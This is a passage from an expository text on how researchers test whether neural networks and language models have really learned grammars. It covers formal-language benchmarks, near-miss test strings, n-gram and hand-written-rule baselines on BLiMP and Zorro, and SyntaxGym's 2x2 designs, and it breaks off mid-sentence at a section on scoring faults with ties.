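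Defenders of rule learning needed a grammar for which knowing short fragments of strings would not help. One candidate uses strings of eight letters, in which each letter in the first half determines the letter in the same position in the second half. D is paired with F, G with L, and K with X, so DFGK must be followed by FDLX. Short fragments do not reveal this rule because the paired letters are four positions apart. If strings could be of any length, no finite-state device could enforce it.

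Theresa Johnstone and David Shanks used this grammar in *Abstractionist and Processing Accounts of Implicit Learning* (2001). People who only memorised strings relied on fragments and performed at chance, while those who looked for a rule and found it classified almost perfectly. This is evidence that people can learn such a rule, but it counts against Reber's claim that they absorb it just by memorising examples.

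Experiments with nested patterns had mixed results. Meinou de Vries, Padraic Monaghan and colleagues (2008) repeated a design that others had used to argue that people learn centre-embedding. Their participants seemed to count letters or look for repetitions, and when these strategies could not identify the wrong strings, there was no evidence that participants had learned the nesting. Martin Rohrmeier, Qiufang Fu and Zoltan Dienes (2012) reported more success with context-free grammars. Their participants learned long-distance relations between classes of words, which knowledge of short fragments could not fully explain, though they found centre-embedding harder than embedding at the end of a string. The experiment by McCoy and colleagues is stronger evidence, because its wrong strings contained only legal pairs.

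### A perfect score from a faulty network

Experimenters can test a neural network far more thoroughly than a person because they can have it classify as many strings as they like. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) did this with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers, the network's internal state, after each symbol. Their program uses the network's classifications to try to build a finite-state device that classifies strings the same way.

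1. An algorithm called L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, submits strings to the network and records which ones it accepts.
2. L* builds the smallest finite-state device that fits the answers so far.
3. The program builds a second, rougher device by sorting the network's internal states into groups and treating each group as one state.
4. It searches for a string on which the two devices lead to different answers, and runs that string through the network.
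5. If the L* device was wrong about the network, the string goes back to L* as a counterexample, and L* revises its device. If the rougher device was wrong, the program splits one of its groups and searches again.
6. The process ends when the two devices agree or time runs out.

A counterexample shows only that the L* device differs from the network. The experimenter can find out whether the network is wrong by comparing its answer with the known grammar.

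One of the languages was a simplified version of lists in the JSON data format. A correct string is a pair of brackets that is either empty or contains items separated by commas, such as `[S,T,F]`. A device with six states can recognise this language. The network got 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it also accepted `[0,F`, which has no closing bracket. L* received 14 strings as counterexamples, the first of them supplied by the experimenters. Eight of the 14 were incorrect strings that the network accepted. After 400 seconds, the extracted device had 441 states and still did not match the network. The method adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so the network had learned something far more complicated than the grammar.

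The test set missed these errors because the same process had generated the training and test strings. A larger test of the same kind might not have helped much. Another network, trained to recognize a simple format for email addresses, had 100% accuracy in training and testing but accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues' method found this string within seconds, while random sampling for up to 400 seconds found no new counterexample.

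Other networks in the same paper do appear to have learned their grammars. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on small, randomly generated regular languages, and for 36 of them the extraction finished with a device for exactly the intended language. Agreement between the two devices does not prove that the network matches them on every string, but it is much better evidence than a test score. A network with a near-perfect score could therefore have learned either the right grammar or a wrong one.

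### Short, long, random and near-miss strings

Weiss and colleagues looked for errors one network at a time. *MLRegTest* measures how common the problem is across 1,800 regular languages, with four types of network and three sizes of training set. Each language has a random and a near-miss test set for short strings, and the same two for long strings. Half the strings in each set are grammatical. Short strings have 20 to 29 symbols, like those in training, and long ones have 31 to 50. The random sets contain grammatical and ungrammatical strings drawn independently. In the near-miss sets, which the benchmark calls adversarial, each grammatical string has an ungrammatical partner that differs from it by one inserted, deleted or replaced symbol.

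| Average accuracy (%) | Random strings | Near-miss strings |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 94.4 | 78.1 |
| Long | 88.8 | 73.4 |

Near misses lower accuracy by about 15 points, and extra length lowers it by about 5. A researcher who looked only at the 94.4% would think the networks had learned most of these languages well. The drop also varies by network. Transformers, the type behind today's large language models, fell from 96.1% on short random strings to 69.0% on long near misses. The GRU, a recurrent network, fell from 97.6% to 84.6%, even though it had the fewest parameters of the four.

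*MLRegTest* also reports that randomly generated grammars are usually too easy. Of the languages produced by thousands of random finite-state devices, on average 87.6% were "strictly local", meaning that a learner can recognise a correct string by checking that it contains no forbidden fragment up to some fixed length. Perruchet and Pacteau attributed this kind of knowledge to Reber's participants. A benchmark of random grammars would therefore mostly reward knowledge of fragments, so *MLRegTest* uses languages written by hand, with software to check which class each belongs to.

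### Making wrong strings

The networks in *MLRegTest* might fail on near misses only because they were trained on random strings. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, included near misses in training. Their program makes half of its wrong strings by choosing a length and filling it with random symbols. For the other half, it takes a right string and makes random edits, usually only one or two. In both cases it checks the result against the grammar and tries again if the string is right.

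Random wrong strings alone would make the task too easy, because most of them look nothing like right ones. In one of the 18 languages, every right string consists of 0s and 1s, then the symbol #, then the same digits backwards, as in 001#100. If a program fills 21 positions at random with these three symbols, the result contains exactly one # only 0.2% of the time. A network could therefore reject 99.8% of such strings by checking for a single #, without comparing the two halves. Changing one digit in a right string keeps the single #, so the network has to compare the halves to detect the error.

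Training on near misses did not solve the problem. Butoi and colleagues found that, on two languages, a transformer had the most trouble with wrong strings only one or two edits away from a right one, although its training had included many of these. The result was similar for a language in which each string lists left and right moves around a circle of five positions and then states the final position. The best network of each type scored 93%, and all three types had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Someone who saw only the 93% might think the networks could follow the moves reliably.

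### One grammar, two generators

A generator needs a probability for each choice the grammar allows, and a network can learn to depend on those probabilities. Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022), in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, trained recurrent networks to recognise strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 0s. A finite-state device for this language needs two states, one for an even count of 0s so far and one for an odd count. The networks scored 100% on new strings from the same generator.

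Dan and colleagues then kept the grammar but changed the probabilities used to generate grammatical strings, so that long runs of 1s became common and the strings grew longer. Accuracy fell to about 66%, and increasing the training set from 2,800 to 4,000 strings did not improve it. The ungrammatical strings in the test still came from the old generator. If the network still rejected nearly all of these, it must have accepted only about a third of the new grammatical strings.

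Changing the training method helped much more than adding examples. When the networks were also trained to output the device's current state after each symbol, accuracy on three similar counting languages rose from about 65% to between 93% and 99%. Networks of this type could therefore represent the rule, but ordinary training had not produced a version that worked on strings from outside the original generator.

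A badly designed generator can even let a network score well without learning the grammar. *MLRegTest* gives the example of a language with 64 letters in which every grammatical string must contain "aa". Suppose a program builds 20-letter strings from left to right and gives each permitted letter an equal chance. The chance of "aa" at any point is only 1 in 4,096, so the program usually reaches the last two positions without it and then has to put it there. Almost every grammatical string would end in "aa", and a network could score nearly 100% by looking only at the last two letters. *MLRegTest* avoids this by making every grammatical string of a given length equally likely.

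### Legal turns without a map

In the experiments so far, networks had to accept or reject whole strings. A language model instead predicts what comes next, so a researcher might check whether its predictions are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how misleading this check can be in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A model that picks a column at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

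Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests, based on a theorem that two openings put a finite-state device in the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. A model that has recovered the device should therefore allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same state (the *compression* test) and different continuations after openings that lead to different states (the *distinction* test). The continuations may need to be long, because two boards in the disc game can allow the same next move for hundreds of turns.

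The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a street map of 4,580 intersections as the known grammar that determines which directions are valid. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
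|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*Scores run from 0 to 1, and the true map would score 1 throughout.*

The compression test is strict because it scores a pair of openings 1 only if the model allows exactly the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. A few small errors could therefore produce a low score. Vafa and colleagues addressed a version of this objection when they reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. That map included streets in physically impossible directions. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan's. The model's errors were therefore not just occasional deviations from a correct map.

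The missing map also mattered in practice. The shortest-route model found a shortest route for 97% of new trips, but when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes were valid. The random-walk model, whose training had covered far more of the ways to travel through the city, still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half of its turns. Models trained on the board game Othello showed the same contrast. One trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

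### Large language models and invented grammars

Most of these networks were small and started with no training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 existing language models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on invented languages. Its context-free grammars build strings in layers without recursion, so each language is finite. But the grammar printed in the paper allows about 34 billion derivations, and the models saw at most 1,024 training strings, so memorising those strings could not have been enough to do well on new ones.

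The usual measure of learning is the probability a model gives to new grammatical strings. Ghosh and colleagues found this misleading, because training also raised the probability of ungrammatical strings that were close to grammatical ones. They propose a discriminative test, scored by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string gets a higher probability per symbol than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the strictest version, each ungrammatical string is one edit away from a grammatical one.

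After fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to fit new examples, all 18 models scored above 0.99 on this version when given enough training strings, such as 512. This is good evidence that large models can learn more than the rough appearance of a language. The test is harder than BLiMP's in one respect, because a correct string has to score higher than incorrect strings in general, not just its own partner.

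The researchers also tested the models on languages made by changing one to five rules of the original grammar. The models did well only on the language closest to the original. Even a learner with a perfect grasp of the original grammar would have no way of knowing the new rules, so this is not really a failure. But it does show that a score near 1 applies to a particular grammar and is little evidence of skill with grammars in general.

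Models did worse when they had to learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. With up to 32 examples, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. In tests on one model, replacing the symbols while keeping the grammar changed these scores a good deal, and symbols that were rare in its original training data gave the worst results. A low score can therefore reflect unfamiliar symbols even when the grammar is no harder.

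### Controlling what a model has seen

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing rules that are common in the training text with rules that are rare can give the wrong answer about how many examples a model needs to learn a rule. A generator that rarely uses a rule will usually differ from other generators in other ways too, such as the length of its strings, and any of these differences could make the rule easier or harder to learn.

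They therefore wrote a program that produces a training set in which a chosen feature occurs an exact number of times. The program needs to know how likely each possible count is, so it replaces each probability in the generator with a list: the probability of no occurrences, of one, of two, and so on. Lists for successive parts of a string combine by the rule

P(n in total) = Σ P(j in the first part) × P(n − j in the second part), for j from 0 to n

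Suppose each part contains the feature at most once, with probability 0.2 for the first part and 0.3 for the second. The chance of exactly one occurrence is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.38. The program uses lists of such probabilities to set the number of occurrences in each string, then draws a string with that number. Generating ordinary training sets until one had the right total would usually take far too long.

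The researchers compared the two methods on randomly generated devices with 50 states and 10 symbols. They measured error as the gap between the device's true probabilities and the model's, counting only the places where the chosen feature occurred. When they set the number of occurrences of a symbol, error fell as the number rose. When they only observed how often the symbol occurred, error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell. The devices that rarely produced the symbol happened to be easier to learn, so someone using the observational method might have wrongly concluded that extra examples make learning harder.

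The same difficulty affects claims about English. A model may do badly on a rare construction because the construction is rare, or because rare constructions tend to occur in longer sentences with less common words. A correlation between frequency and accuracy cannot separate these explanations.

### From invented languages to English

Some of the lessons apply to English tests with little change. Scores depend on how the tester makes wrong sentences, and a model that handles those made one way may fail on those made another way, even if the grammar is the same. BLiMP already avoids the crudest error, since its unacceptable sentences are near misses rather than random strings of words. But each paradigm makes all its near misses in the same way. In *MLRegTest* the edit can fall anywhere in the string, whereas a BLiMP paradigm about *this* and *that* always changes the same part of the sentence,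 so a model can score well by using a narrow shortcut.

However, Weiss and colleagues' networks were trained on output from the same program that generated their test, so they could learn patterns specific to that program. GPT-2 could not have done this with BLiMP, because it was trained before BLiMP existed. Any shortcut it uses on BLiMP must come from patterns in ordinary English, and some of those patterns may be useful well beyond the test.

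The size of the effects does not carry over either. The 15-point drop on near misses is an average over small networks, with at most about 1.1 million parameters, that learned invented languages from no more than 100,000 strings. Networks in *MLRegTest* did worst on languages that require counting in cycles, such as checking for an even number of a's, but no rule of English depends on whether a sentence has an even number of words. Transformers often did worse than older recurrent networks in Butoi and colleagues' experiments, yet they do very well on natural language. The paper leaves the reason for this difference open.

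Researchers cannot fully apply the extraction method to English, because they have no complete grammar to check the strings it finds against. They can still use part of the compression test. "The cats" and "The cats near the tree" both need a plural verb, so a model that follows the English rule should prefer *sleep* to *sleeps* after either. The test has to compare two forms of one verb, because the extra words rightly change which verbs are likely. In a language without meaning, researchers could expect the same probabilities after both openings.

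The fragment explanation of Reber's results is easier to test on English, because an n-gram model knows nothing but fragments.

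## Simple models and hand-written rules that pass the tests

The simplest n-gram model that uses context is a *bigram* model, which predicts each word from only the word before it. Psychologists used one to challenge a well-known argument about how children learn to ask questions.

English speakers turn "The little boy who is crying is hurt" into a question by moving the second *is* to the front, which gives "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" Moving the first *is* gives the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Chomsky argued that people may go for years without hearing a question of this kind. Since children still don't make the mistake, he concluded that they must be born with some knowledge of how sentences are built. Linguists call this the *poverty of the stimulus* argument.

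In *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), Reali and Christiansen trained a bigram model on about 10,000 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children under two. None of the sentences was a question of this kind. The model was then tested on 100 pairs of questions, one correct and one incorrect, and gave the correct one a higher probability in 95 pairs. A trigram model, which uses the previous two words, did so in 92. In a later version of the experiment, the bigram model scored 96%. *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect statistical evidence to favour the right form, and that simple neural networks can use it.

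### The word pair "who is"

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment and got 87%. They then worked out which word pairs had produced the correct choices. The model estimates the probability of a word in this way:

P(word | previous word) = ½ × (count of the pair ÷ count of the previous word) + ½ × (the word's share of all words)

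The formula has a second half because most word pairs in the test questions never occur in such a small set of training sentences. *Who* occurs 47 times in the training sentences, and *is* follows it 12 times. *Is* makes up about 1.4% of all words. The probability of *is* after *who* is therefore ½ × 12/47 + ½ × 0.014, or about 0.135.

The two versions of the question about the little boy each have only three word pairs that the other lacks. In the table, each column compares two pairs that end in the same word.

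| Version | Ends in *is* | Ends in *crying* | Ends in *hurt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 0.135 | is crying: 0.00004 | crying hurt: 0.00003 |
| Incorrect | crying is: 0.007 | who crying: 0.00004 | is hurt: 0.00003 |

None of the pairs in the last two columns occurs in the training sentences. (The mothers said "she's crying", and the model treats *she's* as a single word.) Only the second half of the formula applies to these pairs, and it is the same for both versions, so they cancel out. The correct question is about 19 times as probable as the incorrect one, entirely because of "who is".

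Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the model's 87 correct choices to the word pair "who is" or "that is", which the template put in every correct test question and in none of the incorrect ones. The pair had nothing to do with the rule for forming questions. All 12 examples of "who is" in the training sentences came from simple questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 examples of "that is" came from sentences such as "That is a rose."

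They then changed the materials so that the pair could no longer help. In two experiments they kept the questions but altered the relative pronouns, the *who* and *that* which introduce a clause describing a noun. They either marked these as separate words, "who-rel" and "that-rel", or replaced them with *the*. In three others they used different questions:

- **Object relatives:** "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" against "Is the wagon your sister pushing is red?"
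- **Questions with *does*:** "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" against "Does the boy who play the drum wants a cookie?"
- **Dutch questions**, in which an ordinary verb such as *wil* ("wants") moves to the front. For these the researchers trained the model on Dutch speech to children.

| Materials | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 87 | 13 | 0 |
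| Relative pronouns marked | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| Relative pronouns replaced by *the* | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| Object relatives | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Questions with *does* | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Dutch questions | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

The ties make some of these results look worse than guessing when they are not. With object relatives, the model was right in 70% of the pairs where it had a preference, and it would score 60% overall if ties were decided by coin toss. Scored the same way, it would get between 39% and 49% on the other new materials. A model that had learned to move the main-clause verb would have done well on all of them.

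Reali and Christiansen were right that the mothers' speech contained information that favoured the correct form of one type of question. But the 96% score doesn't measure how well the model had learned the rule. As Kam and colleagues point out, the more powerful models in the original work were also tested on only this one type of question, so their success was no better evidence that they had learned it. Kam and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a model has learned something from data should also show what in the data it learned from.

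### Priming without syntax

People tend to process a sentence more easily when they have just read one with the same structure, which psychologists call *syntactic priming*. In 2019, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen looked for the same effect in 75 recurrent networks. They trained each network a little further on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much this lowered its *surprisal* on 50 new sentences. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high for unexpected words.

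The sentences came from templates for seven sentence types, five of which had different kinds of relative clause. "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" is an example of one type, and "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers" is an example of another. Surprisal fell more when the networks were further trained and tested on the same type. The researchers took this as evidence that the networks represented abstract structure.

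Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, ran the same test on two systems that could not have used the structure of the training sentences. The first was an n-gram model that used sequences of up to four words. It showed a larger effect for matching types in six of the seven cases, although one of those six differences was not statistically significant. Such a model can learn that "that the" is common in sentences like the one about the cake and absent from sentences like the one about the baker.

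For the second, Kodner and Gupta used the original networks but shuffled the words of the 20 further training sentences, leaving the test sentences in their normal order. Matching types again produced a larger effect in six of seven cases, this time significantly. Shuffling removed the syntax but kept the vocabulary. The original templates produced only sentences that made sense, so verbs that suit one type of sentence would tend to appear in both its training and its test sentences.

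Both effects were smaller than those the original experiment found with normal sentences, though the effect from scrambled sentences was about ten times as large as the n-gram model's. Kodner and Gupta suggest that word order and vocabulary together account for the full effect, but they did not test the combination, and the remaining difference could be due to syntax. Their stronger argument is that the original study counted any significantly larger effect for matching types as a success, whatever its size, and both baselines also met that standard. A better test would have measured how far the networks exceeded the baselines.

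The networks in the scrambled experiment had already been trained on ordinary text, so they may well have learned some syntax. The experiment shows only that this kind of priming can occur without syntax.

### A 5-gram model against BabyBERTa

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) applied simple baselines to two whole benchmarks, BLiMP and *Zorro*. Zorro is a similar template-generated test, with 23 paradigms and a vocabulary suited to models that have learned only from speech to children. Zorro's makers had built such a model, BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about five million words.

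Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same speech, one to predict words and the other to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. A program had first labelled every word with its part of speech. They also counted how often at least one of the two models was right.

| System | Zorro (%) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91 | 60.72 |
| 5-gram, words | 63.44 | 50.72 |
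| 5-gram, parts of speech | 57.59 | 37.93 |
| At least one 5-gram right | 83.43 | 68.32 |
| Hand-written rules | 93.97 | 84.35 |

At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 paradigms and 23 of BLiMP's 67. On those paradigms, BabyBERTa's score isn't evidence that it learned more than local word patterns.

BabyBERTa looks stronger in the overall averages. It led the better 5-gram model by 15 points on Zorro and 10 on BLiMP, where the 5-gram model scored close to chance. The parts-of-speech model fell below 50% on BLiMP, probably because the two sentences in many pairs have the same sequence of labels (*himself* and *herself*, for example, are both pronouns), and a tie counts as wrong.

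The fourth row of the table is also weak evidence, because two coin tosses would include at least one right answer 75% of the time. If the two 5-gram models made their errors independently, we would expect from their separate scores about 84% on Zorro and 69% on BLiMP, almost exactly what the table shows. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues present the row as a sign that surface patterns can solve many paradigms, though they grant that it is not a fair comparison with BabyBERTa.

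The paper also argues that Zorro is a weaker test than BLiMP. Its better evidence is that the hand-written rules score almost ten points higher on Zorro. It also claims that the 5-gram word model scores far higher on Zorro than the original 5-gram baseline did on BLiMP, but the difference in the table is only 2.24 points (63.44% against 61.2%).

### Rules written by hand

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote rules for every paradigm using only the spelling, order or number of words. Here are four of the rules, with BabyBERTa's scores for comparison.

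| Paradigm | Choose the sentence that... | Rule (%) | BabyBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro, questions about an object | has *the* as its second word | 100 | 99 |
| Zorro, *more* and *fewer* | contains *more* or *fewer* | 100 | 65 |
| BLiMP, echo questions | does not start with "Wh" | 100 | 52 |
| BLiMP, number of reflexive pronouns | has an even number of words ending in *s* | about 80 | 74 |

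An echo question repeats a statement with a question word in it, such as "John is fixing which bikes?" The unacceptable partner moves only the question word to the front, as in "Which is John fixing bikes?" Every unacceptable sentence in the paradigm therefore starts with "Wh", and no acceptable one does. The rule for reflexive pronouns selects "Many girls insulted themselves" over "Many girls insulted herself" because the first sentence has two words ending in *s*, *girls* and *themselves*.

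The rules scored higher than BabyBERTa on 22 of Zorro's paradigms and, according to conference slides by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, on 61 of BLiMP's. They were perfect on 14 of Zorro's. Their lowest score on Zorro was 52.75%, on a paradigm where the right pronoun depends on whether a name is usually a man's or a woman's. Neither syntax nor counting or spelling can determine that, so this paradigm tests vocabulary more than grammar.

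The rules also did poorly on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement. They scored only about 50% and 55% on the two of its six paradigms that include a *distractor*, another noun between the subject and the verb. But the paper notes that matching the verb to the first noun would work every time in these two paradigms, because the subject always comes first. In the other four, the subject and verb are adjacent, so a bigram model could in principle solve them.

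### Sentences written by linguists

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend *LI-Adger*, a collection of sentences that linguists wrote by hand. It has 519 types of sentence, 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight sentences with the same structure but different words, and all of them make sense. For example, "John tried to win" contrasts with "John tried himself to win". People rated every sentence on a numerical scale, so the collection records how acceptable each sentence is as well as which one in a pair is better.

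The researchers formed 2,391 minimal pairs from these sentences. People's ratings favoured the intended sentence 95.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for individual judgments on BLiMP. All the models were further below people here than on BLiMP. The researchers also tested a trigram model, scored with a formula that corrects for sentence length and for rare words:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − sum of log P(each word on its own)) ÷ number of words

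With this correction, the trigram model did about as well as BabyBERTa and nearly as well as a version of RoBERTa, a larger model of the same family, that was trained on 10 million words. However, the trigram model was trained on 100 million words of British English, 20 times as many as the BabyBERTa trained on speech to children. The result shows that a model with two words of context can do well on sentences that experts wrote, but not that it learns as much as BabyBERTa from the same amount of text.

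A second test measured consistency. If a judgment depends on structure, eight sentences with the same structure should get similar scores. The researchers put human ratings and model scores on a common scale and calculated the standard deviation within each set of eight.

| Source of the scores | Average spread within a set |
|---|---|
| People | 0.288 |
| Trigram model, log probability | 0.331 |
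| BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia | 0.451 |
| Other neural models | 0.518 to 0.554 |
| Trigram model, SLOR | 0.599 |

The neural models were much less consistent than people, and their spread seemed to grow as training data and accuracy increased. Their scores also correlated more closely with one another than with human ratings. This counts against treating their probabilities as human-like judgments. It is weaker evidence about what they know, because a sentence's probability changes whenever a common word replaces a rare one, even if the model handles the structure perfectly. The results also depend on the scoring method, since the same trigram model was the most human-like system when scored by log probability and the least human-like when scored by SLOR.

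### Do positive results mean more than negative ones?

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues were replying to an argument in Warstadt and Bowman's *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (2022). Warstadt and Bowman want to use models to find out what people need in order to learn a language. Their method is to train a model without something that might help and test whether it still learns.

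One of their examples is "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", which has three clauses inside one another. A researcher could remove every sentence like this from the training text and then test whether the model chooses *lives* over *live* in such sentences. If the model succeeds without having had any advantage over a child, then a child should not need to hear such sentences either. If it fails, the missing sentences may not be the reason, because the model also lacked sight, touch and conversation, any of which might have made up for those sentences.

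Even if models and children were equally hard to imitate, positive results would mean more than negative ones if researchers can handicap a model more easily than they can give it all of a child's advantages. For example, they can cut a model's training text, but they can't easily give it a child's experience of the world. Current models have a large advantage in text. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that a child hears between tens of millions and 100 million words before puberty, while GPT-3 learned from about 200 billion.

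Warstadt and Bowman's argument is consistent with the earlier point that we learn more when a model fails a finite test than when it passes, because the two concern different inferences. The earlier point is about inferring what a model knows from its test score, and a pass can mislead there. Warstadt and Bowman infer what a person could learn from what a model knows, and for that purpose success is more useful than failure. They take for granted that the score shows what the model knows.

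Vázquez Martínez and colleagues dispute the first step. They argue that if a model can pass the test in a way humans don't, a positive result is "inconclusive at best". They add that anyone who accepts LI-Adger accuracy as proof would have to call the trigram model as good a model of language learning as BabyBERTa. Kam and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem clearly. The bigram model scored 96% without learning how to form such questions. Because it had no inborn grammar and far less language than a child, a careless reader could take its score as proof that children need no inborn grammar to form them.

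Warstadt and Bowman partly anticipate this objection. They accept that two systems can behave alike while working differently. But they say the evidence that the systems share a mechanism gets stronger as more of their behaviour matches, which is a good reason to use many different tests.

Warstadt and Bowman report that models trained on 100 million words, about as much text as a person encounters, came within two points of human accuracy on at most two of BLiMP's 12 phenomena. A model trained on 30 billion words did so on six.

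### Does a model use the shortcut?

A rule that solves a paradigm proves that a system could pass without knowing the grammar, but not that any particular model did so. In their slides, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe the rules as illustrations and say that tests of behaviour alone cannot settle which method a model uses.

There are good reasons to doubt that models use most of these rules. The researchers wrote them knowing which sentences were correct and which paradigm each pair came from, and a language model is given neither piece of information. A model also has to use the same knowledge throughout, whereas the rules contradict one another. For the filler–gap paradigms in which the verb has an object, the rule is to choose the sentence without "wh", and for those in which the object is missing, it is to choose the sentence with "wh". Each rule scores 99% or more where it applies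 and would score close to zero on the other paradigms. A system could switch between them only by noticing whether the object is missing, which is most of what the paradigms are meant to test. No single simple strategy could therefore reach the 84.35%.

A shortcut is a more plausible explanation for a high score if a model could learn it from ordinary text. Any model trained on English will learn that *is* often follows *who*, so it was reasonable to suspect that this pair explained the bigram model's success. Nothing in ordinary English would lead a model to prefer sentences with an even number of words ending in *s*. In Bayesian terms, both shortcuts have a high chance of passing their tests, but the second has very low prior odds.

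The n-gram baselines are more informative because they learn from text, as language models do. On BLiMP's four agreement paradigms without distractors, the original 5-gram baseline scored only slightly below the neural models, so success there is little evidence that a model has learned structure. On the paradigms with distractors, it scored far below 50%. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues give the pair "Some patients who dislike Kendra negotiate" and "Some patients who dislike Kendra negotiates". The singular name "Kendra" comes just before the verb, so a model that relies on the nearest words will tend to choose *negotiates*.

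GPT-2 did better, averaging 86.4% over the six agreement paradigms. Even if it scored 100% on the four easy ones, it must have averaged at least 59% on the two with distractors. Local word patterns cannot explain that score, though a first-noun rule could. The gap is wider on reflexive pronoun agreement, where the 5-gram baseline scored 47.9% and GPT-2 scored 99.3%. The pronoun is often too far from its noun for the 5-gram model to connect them. But these sentences contain only one noun before the pronoun, so GPT-2 did not have to pick the right noun from several.

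The same defence does not work for BabyBERTa. It scored 29.0% and 35.6% on the two distractor paradigms, close to the 26.2% and 28.3% of the 5-gram model trained on the same speech. Its errors suggest that it relied on nearby nouns too. Any defence of neural models therefore has to be specific to a model and a paradigm.

### Four sentences instead of two

A test can also be designed to block many shortcuts. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) built 34 sets of test sentences, which are part of the SyntaxGym project. Most of the sets use a *2×2 design*, in which two changes combine to give four versions of each item. For example, the filler–gap items vary the word after *know* and whether the verb has an object.

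| | Object present | Object missing |
|---|---|---|
| *that* | I know that our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests (acceptable) | I know that our uncle grabbed in front of the guests (unacceptable) |
| *what* | I know what our uncle grabbed the food in front of the guests (unacceptable) | I know what our uncle grabbed in front of the guests (acceptable) |

A model passes an item only if it meets two conditions:

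1. "The food" has a higher surprisal after *what* than after *that*.
2. When the object is missing, "in front of the guests" has a higher surprisal after *that* than after *what*.

Each condition compares the same words in two contexts, so how common those words are makes no difference. A general preference for *that* over *what* does not help either, because the measurement starts later in the sentence. A model that did not use the link between *what* and the missing object would meet both conditions only by chance, 25% of the time.

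BLiMP scores the two halves of this contrast separately. The seven recent models averaged 96.0% with the object present and 24.7% with it missing, or about 60% overall. If BLiMP matched its items and required both answers to be right, those models could average no more than 24.7%. However, BLiMP's scoring may be partly responsible for the low score with the object missing. The probability of the whole sentence includes the probability of *what* itself, so a model could connect *what* to the missing object and still assign a higher probability to the sentence with *that*. Hu and colleagues' method would give such a model credit.

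Their agreement items work in a similar way. To pass an item, a model has to prefer *knows* after "The farmer near the clerks" and *know* after "The farmers near the clerk". A model that always prefers *know* gets half of the comparisons right but passes no items. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun also passes none, since it gets both comparisons wrong.

Hu and colleagues designed most of the sets so that a 5-gram model could not beat chance, which is about 25% overall, and it never scored much higher than that. All the neural models did significantly better. The largest version of GPT-2 had the highest score, more than twice that of the weakest neural model. The researchers also made versions of five sets with extra phrases before the words they measured, and the largest GPT-2 stayed near 100% on these. This is much stronger evidence of grammatical knowledge than a high score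 on adjacent subjects and verbs, because a model that relied on local word patterns or fixed preferences for certain words would have failed.

Some shortcuts would still pass these tests. The subject is the first noun in all three sets of agreement items, so a rule that matches the verb to the first noun would pass them all. The items for centre-embedding have only two versions each, such as "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" and "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". A model could choose correctly just because *painted* is more likely than *deteriorated* after *artist*. Hu and colleagues' longer version, "the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated", separates *artist* from *painted* and makes that shortcut harder to use. The 34 sets also cover only 16 of the 47 phenomena that the researchers counted in a standard syntax textbook.

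## Faults in items, labels and scoring

A system can get a perfect score on BLiMP without knowing any grammar because one scoring program mishandles ties. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, found this fault while testing simple systems for BabyLM, a contest for models trained on at most 100 million words.

### Ties counted as correct

One of their systems considers only how common each word is. It gives every word a score,

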